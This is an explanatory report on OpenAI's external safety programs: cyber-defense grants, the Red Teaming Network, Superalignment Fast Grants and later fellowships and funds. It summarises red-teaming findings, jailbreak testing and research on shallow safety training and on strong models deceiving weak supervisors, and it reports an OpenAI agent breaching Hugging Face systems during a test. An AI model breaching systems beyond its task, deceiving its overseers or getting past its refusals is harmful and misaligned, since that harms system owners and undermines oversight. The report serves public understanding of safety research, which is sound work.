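In March 2025, OpenAI widened the grant program and listed five priorities: patching software, keeping training data private, detecting and responding to advanced attackers, connecting AI reliably to security tools, and making AI agents harder to attack. It also added "microgrants" of API credits, which let researchers try out an idea quickly. At the same time, it raised the top reward in its separate bug bounty program to $100,000.

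In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) committed $10 million in API credits to the program, nominally making it ten times larger. It also introduced a scheme that gives vetted defenders access to OpenAI's more capable security models. OpenAI now wanted grant applicants with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four teams, the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. They differ from the academics and individuals of 2023. An established company can probably repair more software with credits, but a newcomer with an untested idea may need a salary more than computing.

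OpenAI then started larger efforts outside the grant program. In June it launched Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects deal with bugs (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). On September 3 it announced $1 billion for people who protect essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a mix of subsidized access to its security models and products, training, technical support and partnerships.

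On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because one of its AI agents had breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI could present help for defenders as a public service in 2023, but by 2026 it was also a way to reduce a danger that OpenAI's own models had increased.

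### How the Red Teaming Network works

OpenAI recruited individual experts for the Red Teaming Network until December 1, 2023. It wanted people from about thirty fields, including chemistry, law, child safety and linguistics, and did not require experience with AI. It favored applicants from varied countries and backgrounds who were fluent in more than one language. It also asked that applicants have no conflicts of interest.

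Network members were not guaranteed work, because OpenAI chose testers for each project. It paid them for their time and agreed on a number of hours with each person, which could be as few as five to ten a year. Members could discuss testing methods with one another between projects. OpenAI described the network as a complement to outside audits.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company runs a round of testing. OpenAI's staff first decide which risks matter most and which experts they need. They then choose a version of the model, give the testers instructions and access to it, and ask them to record each problem and its severity. Afterward, staff check whether each example breaks an existing rule or calls for a new one.

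Testers who get an early version of a model, without safeguards, can find dangerous abilities while OpenAI still has time to respond, but later training may make their findings obsolete. A version close to release gives a more realistic picture of the risks to users but leaves less time to fix them. OpenAI gave testers several versions of its o1 models between early August and mid-September 2024.

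### What outside testers found

The clearest example of a finding that changed a safeguard comes from GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. Testers found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering. This could alarm users, and voice imitation could also help someone commit fraud by impersonation. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to develop safeguards that keep the model to its preset voices and an automated test that detects when it uses another voice.

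Such a test lets OpenAI check later versions without asking people to find the same fault again. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar process for the image generator DALL·E 3. Testers found gaps in its defenses against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate a larger set of prompts based on some of theirs, then checked that the system refused or safely rewrote the ones that broke its rules.

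These cases show that outside testing changed OpenAI's products, but they do not show how much the network added to the company's earlier work with outside experts. Ahmad and colleagues describe the network as a source of individual experts, alongside academic groups and specialist companies, but do not report the network's findings separately.

OpenAI publishes many of the findings in system cards, reports that accompany its models and describe their tests, risks and safeguards. More than 100 outside experts tested GPT-4o, according to ConductAtlas' *External Red Teaming Disclosure*, which summarizes that model's card. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology, as well as feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The two numbers are not comparable because the partners reported on real uses of the model and were not necessarily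 looking for harmful behavior.

OpenAI has meanwhile come to do much more automated testing. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects. Human experts and external testers also worked on that model, and OpenAI continued internal and external red teaming for GPT-6 Astra. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

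Ahmad and colleagues had expected part of this change. As models improve, testers need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous and more effort to get a harmful one. Automation can repeat known kinds of attack on a scale people can't match, and it spares them from reading disturbing material. People remain most useful where nobody yet knows what to measure. For instance, OpenAI had less reason to build a test for voice imitation before testers heard GPT-4o imitate a user.

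### Confidential work and outside audits

The two programs' opposite rules on publication are reasonable. People can use a defense such as StruQ only if they know how it works, and publishing it also lets them find its weaknesses, as later researchers did with SecAlign. Publishing an unfixed fault in a new model, however, could help attackers, which Ahmad and colleagues give as a reason to restrict information about newly found jailbreaks.

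However, that reason for confidentiality applies mainly until OpenAI has fixed the fault, and OpenAI's terms allow confidentiality indefinitely. OpenAI responds that it has published many red teaming findings and that members remain free to publish their own research. Those are real concessions, but readers of a system card still can't compare it with the testers' original reports or know whether a tester thought the model wasn't ready.

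OpenAI also controls who tests, what they test and for how long. Ahmad and colleagues defend the company's role in setting the first priorities, saying that its staff know the model best and that outside experts then refine or broaden the list. They also argue that independent testers make the results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. The network only partly reduces these conflicts, since its members depend on OpenAI for pay and future invitations. Unpaid testing would be unfair to the testers, and there is no evidence that this dependence has softened their findings, but confidentiality makes that difficult to check.

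Early access also creates a conflict of interest, because testers who do research or run businesses can learn about a model before their competitors. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners". Choosing testers more openly would make this advantage fairer but would not remove it.

Ahmad and colleagues accept that red teaming alone is not enough. A model may change after the test, and finding a risk does not determine how much risk is acceptable. They call for "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold companies accountable for what testers discover. The network has neither, because its members can report a danger but cannot stop a release.

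Some outside checks now exist beside it. In April 2026, OpenAI gave US and British government testing bodies access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security model, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. On December 3, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for internal control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

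Auditors could examine whether a company acted on its testers' warnings, something the testers may be unable to find out or discuss. The auditors' independence will depend on what the companies let them see and publish. The companies will hire the auditors, and the accord behind the deadlines is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

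## Superalignment Fast Grants: money for outside alignment research

AI companies use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. People compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until the reward model scores its answers highly.

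This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that people will lose this ability as models become superhuman. A model trained on unreliable ratings could learn to imitate what a person would say, mistakes included, instead of giving its own best answer.

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve this problem. It released this paper, the team's first, on the day it opened the grants.

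### What OpenAI offered

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI generally planned to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would control it. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. Applications were due by February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of that date.

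OpenAI asked recipients for a brief email on their progress every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end. It also invited them to an online workspace with its own researchers and planned to hold office hours. These conditions were lighter than those of Democratic Inputs.

OpenAI originally planned to offer prizes as well. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk given a few days before the paper came out, Burns (2023) mentioned $7 million in grants and over $2 million in prizes for the best work building on it. OpenAI later canceled the prizes and moved the money into the grants, which may explain most of the increase to $10 million. The change probably helped newcomers, since researchers competing for a prize must first find another way to pay for their work.

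OpenAI was especially interested in weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of its new paper. The program also covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might make it possible to build a lie detector for AI. It included scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems, as well as work on honesty, resistance to attacks and better tests.

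### The weak-to-strong experiment

No superhuman models were available to study in 2023, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

1. They trained the small model on a task with correct answers, then used it to label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model, the "student", on those labels.
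3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

If the student merely copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the small model. Burns and colleagues measured how far it got beyond that:

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (perfectly supervised model − supervisor)

For example, in a side experiment on recognizing images, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the perfectly supervised model 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, so it recovered 41.5% of the gap. A student can recover a larger share of its gap and still be less accurate. A less capable student recovered 57.8% but was right only 60.7% of the time, because perfect supervision would have brought it to just 63.7%.

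The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, OpenAI's most capable at the time. The weakest supervisors were roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student | Nearly 80%, by encouraging the student to trust its own judgment |
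| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size | Higher, by training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Higher, by first training on similar text without labels, but still far from the full gap |

In ordinary training, the student is penalized whenever it disagrees with a label. The method behind the 80% figure adds a reward for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. This can work because a large model has already learned much from its general training and may need the labels only to identify the task. In line with this explanation, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, puts the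 resulting model's performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The last row of the table matters most for alignment because a reward model in RLHF predicts people's preferences. The experiment therefore supported OpenAI's warning about RLHF more than it supported any particular solution.

The analogy also made the problem easier in some ways. GPT-4 had learned from text in which people did these tasks well, but there may be no superhuman examples for a future model to learn from. A future model will probably also be very good at imitating people, so it could pick up its supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 picked up a small model's.

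Burns and colleagues could check the student against correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have. When an audience member raised this at the talk, Burns suggested checking whether the labels fit several very different ways of doing the task, in which case people should not trust the result. Burns left most of this to future research.

Other researchers soon took up the subject. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines the danger that a strong model could deceive its weak supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) examines which training examples make the method work. The useful ones contain both an easy pattern, which lets the supervisor label them correctly, and a harder pattern that the student can learn. Two years after OpenAI presented its method as a proof of concept, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory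 and Practice* (2025) and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) still addressed how best to train the student.

### Recipients and their research

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or less than 2%, according to the University of Virginia's announcement, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024). Yu Meng, an assistant professor there, received $200,000. If OpenAI and Schmidt spent the full $10 million, the average award was also $200,000.

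OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients. The nonprofit's tax filing names some of the universities but not the researchers or their projects. Some recipients can be identified because they thanked the program in their papers.

Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda of Princeton University were two of them. Their 2024 paper with colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model produces one at a time. The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma that had not had safety training. Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma 85.4%. When they made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

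A model can therefore appear safe just by learning to start a refusal, and attackers who get past the opening words can often get the rest of the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples, because people rarely write an answer that begins by helping with a harmful request and then refuses. When they added such examples, the model became more resistant to several common attacks. The research concerned the models of its time, but it is directly relevant to the program's question because human raters could easily mistake such shallow training for real safety.

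Rylan Schaeffer, a Stanford researcher, held one of the student fellowships while working on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Model collapse is the gradual decline in quality when each generation of a model learns from text or images that earlier generations produced. According to the paper, developers can avoid it by adding the generated material to the original data instead of replacing that data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that accumulating data this way keeps the model's error under control.

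*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, but both results may be right. The paper compares the mixture with the same amount of purely real data, and errors can stop growing from one generation to the next while still being higher than they would be with real data alone. The work is only indirectly connected to controlling superhuman AI. The fellowship seems to have left Schaeffer considerable freedom.

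### The end of the Superalignment team

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received close to that amount. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power, even though the team was using far less than its promised share.

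One of these people said that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. In the latter case, OpenAI might not yet have been behind schedule when it closed the team after ten months. But a promise this vague made it hard for the team to plan.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the article, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his own departure. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat" to products. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other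 work. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about how to control future ones.

Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. Either way, OpenAI was offering outsiders money for computing while its own team was short of computing power.

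The grants continued after the team closed. The nonprofit reported paying nearly $5 million in these grants in 2024, and the University of Virginia announced Meng's award that September, four months after the closure. It is unclear whether OpenAI held a second round or renewed the student fellowships, as it had hoped to do. It is also unclear who, if anyone, took over the office hours and other contact with OpenAI's researchers.

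### More research, or a substitute for it?

The grants brought money and new people into a small field, and because grantees had to publish, everyone could use the results. OpenAI's funding did not stop Qi and colleagues from exposing a weakness in the kind of safety training that OpenAI and its competitors relied on, although the models they tested belonged to other companies.

But a company can influence a field without interfering in anyone's results. OpenAI chose both the priorities and the winners, and it particularly wanted more research on an approach its own team had just introduced. Recipients, like paid red teamers, also have a reason not to offend the company, though there is no evidence that any of them held back criticism. Without a list of recipients, outsiders can't check whether the program favored certain views.

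The grants could also have served as a substitute for safety work inside OpenAI, though they do not seem to have started that way, since the Superalignment team's own leaders helped create them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI developers are in a unique position to do research that requires the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are better placed to explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. If that is right, the grants could not make up for the loss of the team.

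### The 2026 Safety Fellowship

The question of substitution came up again on April 6, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. They can work remotely or in a shared office in Berkeley, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). They get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

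The 2023 student fellowship lasted a year and was part of a program on superhuman AI. The new fellowship also covers existing systems, including privacy, misuse and the supervision of AI agents. Its mentors work more closely with the fellows. This closer mentoring may lead to better research, but it gives OpenAI more influence over what the fellows do.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) contrasts the fellowship with the closure of OpenAI's internal teams. After dissolving its Superalignment team, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. It announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker published an investigation into its safety record. OpenAI must have started planning the fellowship earlier, since it already had dates, an office and an application form, but it may have timed the announcement for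 publicity.

In *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, Waters (2026) points out that researchers in such programs usually have no say over product releases. OpenAI did not explain how it would use the fellows' findings in its decisions. Anthropic runs a similar program, and Google, Microsoft and Meta also pay for outside research, so a researcher who wants to avoid depending on OpenAI may end up depending on a competitor.

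### The Alignment Project

Two months before the fellowship, OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body. OpenAI said its money would not affect how the institute chose projects and would only allow it to fund more of those it had already vetted.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and the institute published a complete list of the 60 winners. The winners include economists studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists trying to make the results of training more predictable.

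OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists more than a dozen other backers, including Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian research organization CIFAR and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by Eric Schmidt. With so many funders, no single company can easily punish a researcher by withdrawing its support.

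The arrangement leaves some conflicts of interest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, received one of the grants. Zico Kolter, also on the advisory board, became a director of OpenAI in 2024. The institute did not explain in its announcement how it handles such overlaps, but it published the winners' names, so outsiders can identify the overlaps and ask about them.

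The technology news site DIGIT criticized the amount, calling £27 million a "rounding error" next to what companies spend on developing AI. In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), the head of a British cloud company warns against relying too heavily on big technology companies for such funding, though the cloud company competes with some of them.

Government selection does not guarantee continued funding either. In February 2026, the government expected a second round of grants to open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute still planned other grants for academics.
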